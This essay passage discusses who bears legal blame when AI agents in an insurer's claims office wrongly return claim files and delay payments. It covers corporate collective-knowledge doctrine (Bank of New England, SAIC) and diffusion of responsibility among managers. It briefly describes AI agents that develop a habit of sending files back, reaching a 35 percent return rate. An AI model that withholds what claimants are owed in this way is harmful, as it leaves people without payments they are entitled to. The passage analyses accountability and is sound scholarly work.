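Making the insurer pay doesn't settle what to do about its managers. List holds people responsible for what a group or an AI system does only to the extent that they carried out the action, authorized it or helped to design the system. In the claims office, AI agents sent the files back, but the managers helped to design the system by choosing the scores, and the executives authorized it by approving the office. How much blame they deserve depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Managers who were surprised by the first rise in returned files are easier to excuse than managers who watched the rate reach 35 percent and didn't change the scores.

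If we blame only the office, these people may escape blame. The insurer can say that its agents developed the habit by themselves, pay a fine with shareholders' money and keep the same managers. It might also put the office in a separate company with no assets, so that claimants would have nobody to sue who could pay them. List's demand for assets or insurance would help prevent this, and he insists that nobody should escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

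If we blame only individuals, claimants may find that nobody did anything very wrong. The finance director asked for lower payouts, the fraud team asked for complete paperwork, and a developer trained a cautious model. Each can say that their own decision was reasonable and that several other people's decisions also mattered. Their small shares of blame may add up to far less than the harm.

Both dangers are worse if we assume there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. When two people commit a robbery, convicting one doesn't acquit the other. A court could likewise make the insurer compensate claimants while a regulator disciplined the managers. Waltermann, at Maastricht University, considers it a misconception that we shouldn't hold AI systems legally responsible because people would then hide behind them. It seems possible to prevent that by keeping those people liable too.

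For the claims office, the greater risk seems to be failing to hold the managers responsible, because they are easy to find and could have changed the scores. A harm for which nobody is held responsible is more likely when agents from several companies interact. For example, if an assessor that runs on a rented model and a repair firm's agent keep sending each other queries, each company can plausibly blame the other.

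### How courts decide what a company knows

American courts have faced a similar problem with human companies, where each employee may know only part of what makes the company's conduct illegal. In 1909, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could attribute to a corporation the knowledge and purposes of its agents, meaning people acting with its authority. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could get around this rule by dividing employees into separate units so that nobody knew all the facts.

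The best-known response is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. A customer had withdrawn large sums of cash on 31 occasions. According to LexPlug's summary, the bank had to report any single cash transfer above $10,000, even if the customer used several smaller checks to get the money. The court held that a corporation could willfully break this rule through what its employees knew collectively, or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties. The law firm Covington writes in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) that the resulting doctrine treats a corporation as knowing the sum of what its employees know, even if no employee knows it all.

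Suppose human clerks staff the claims office. One knows that a claimant's receipt has arrived, another knows that the policy covers the loss, and a third knows that the legal deadline for payment has passed. None of them knows that the office is illegally withholding money, but under this doctrine a court could decide that the insurer does.

Nobody has put the three facts together, and the insurer may have no procedure for doing so, so this isn't the group belief that List and Pettit describe, though it may look like it. The court can still count the insurer as knowing the facts, for the practical reason that a company shouldn't escape its duties by keeping its employees apart. The court doesn't have to decide whether a company has a mind, or whether the insurer wanted to delay the payment.

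Later courts have limited the collective-knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of seeking payment from it while breaking conflict-of-interest rules. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out the judgment against the contractor because the jury had received a collective-knowledge instruction. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) explains that the False Claims Act required the government to show that employees acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, which it couldn't do by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". Covington notes that the doctrine appears only sporadically in case law.

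Each of the three clerks in the example knows only an innocent fact, so the 2010 ruling would probably protect the insurer from a claim under that Act. The insurer would face a greater risk of liability if someone had noticed the pattern and chosen not to look into it. The National Law Review expected the ruling to draw attention to companies' systems, structures and processes, which is where we would look for signs of such recklessness.

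An organization designed as Waites proposes keeps its agents' information separate so that they can check one another's work, but it may look much like a company that separates its employees to avoid liability. The insurer could reduce this problem by giving a person or another agent access to every record and a duty to look for patterns. This is easier with AI agents, because they can keep a written record of everything they read and send.

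Both cases concern human employees, so they leave open whether a company knows something that only its AI agents have recorded. If the insurer's managers had read the return rate in their own reports, they couldn't use that uncertainty to deny knowing about the delays.
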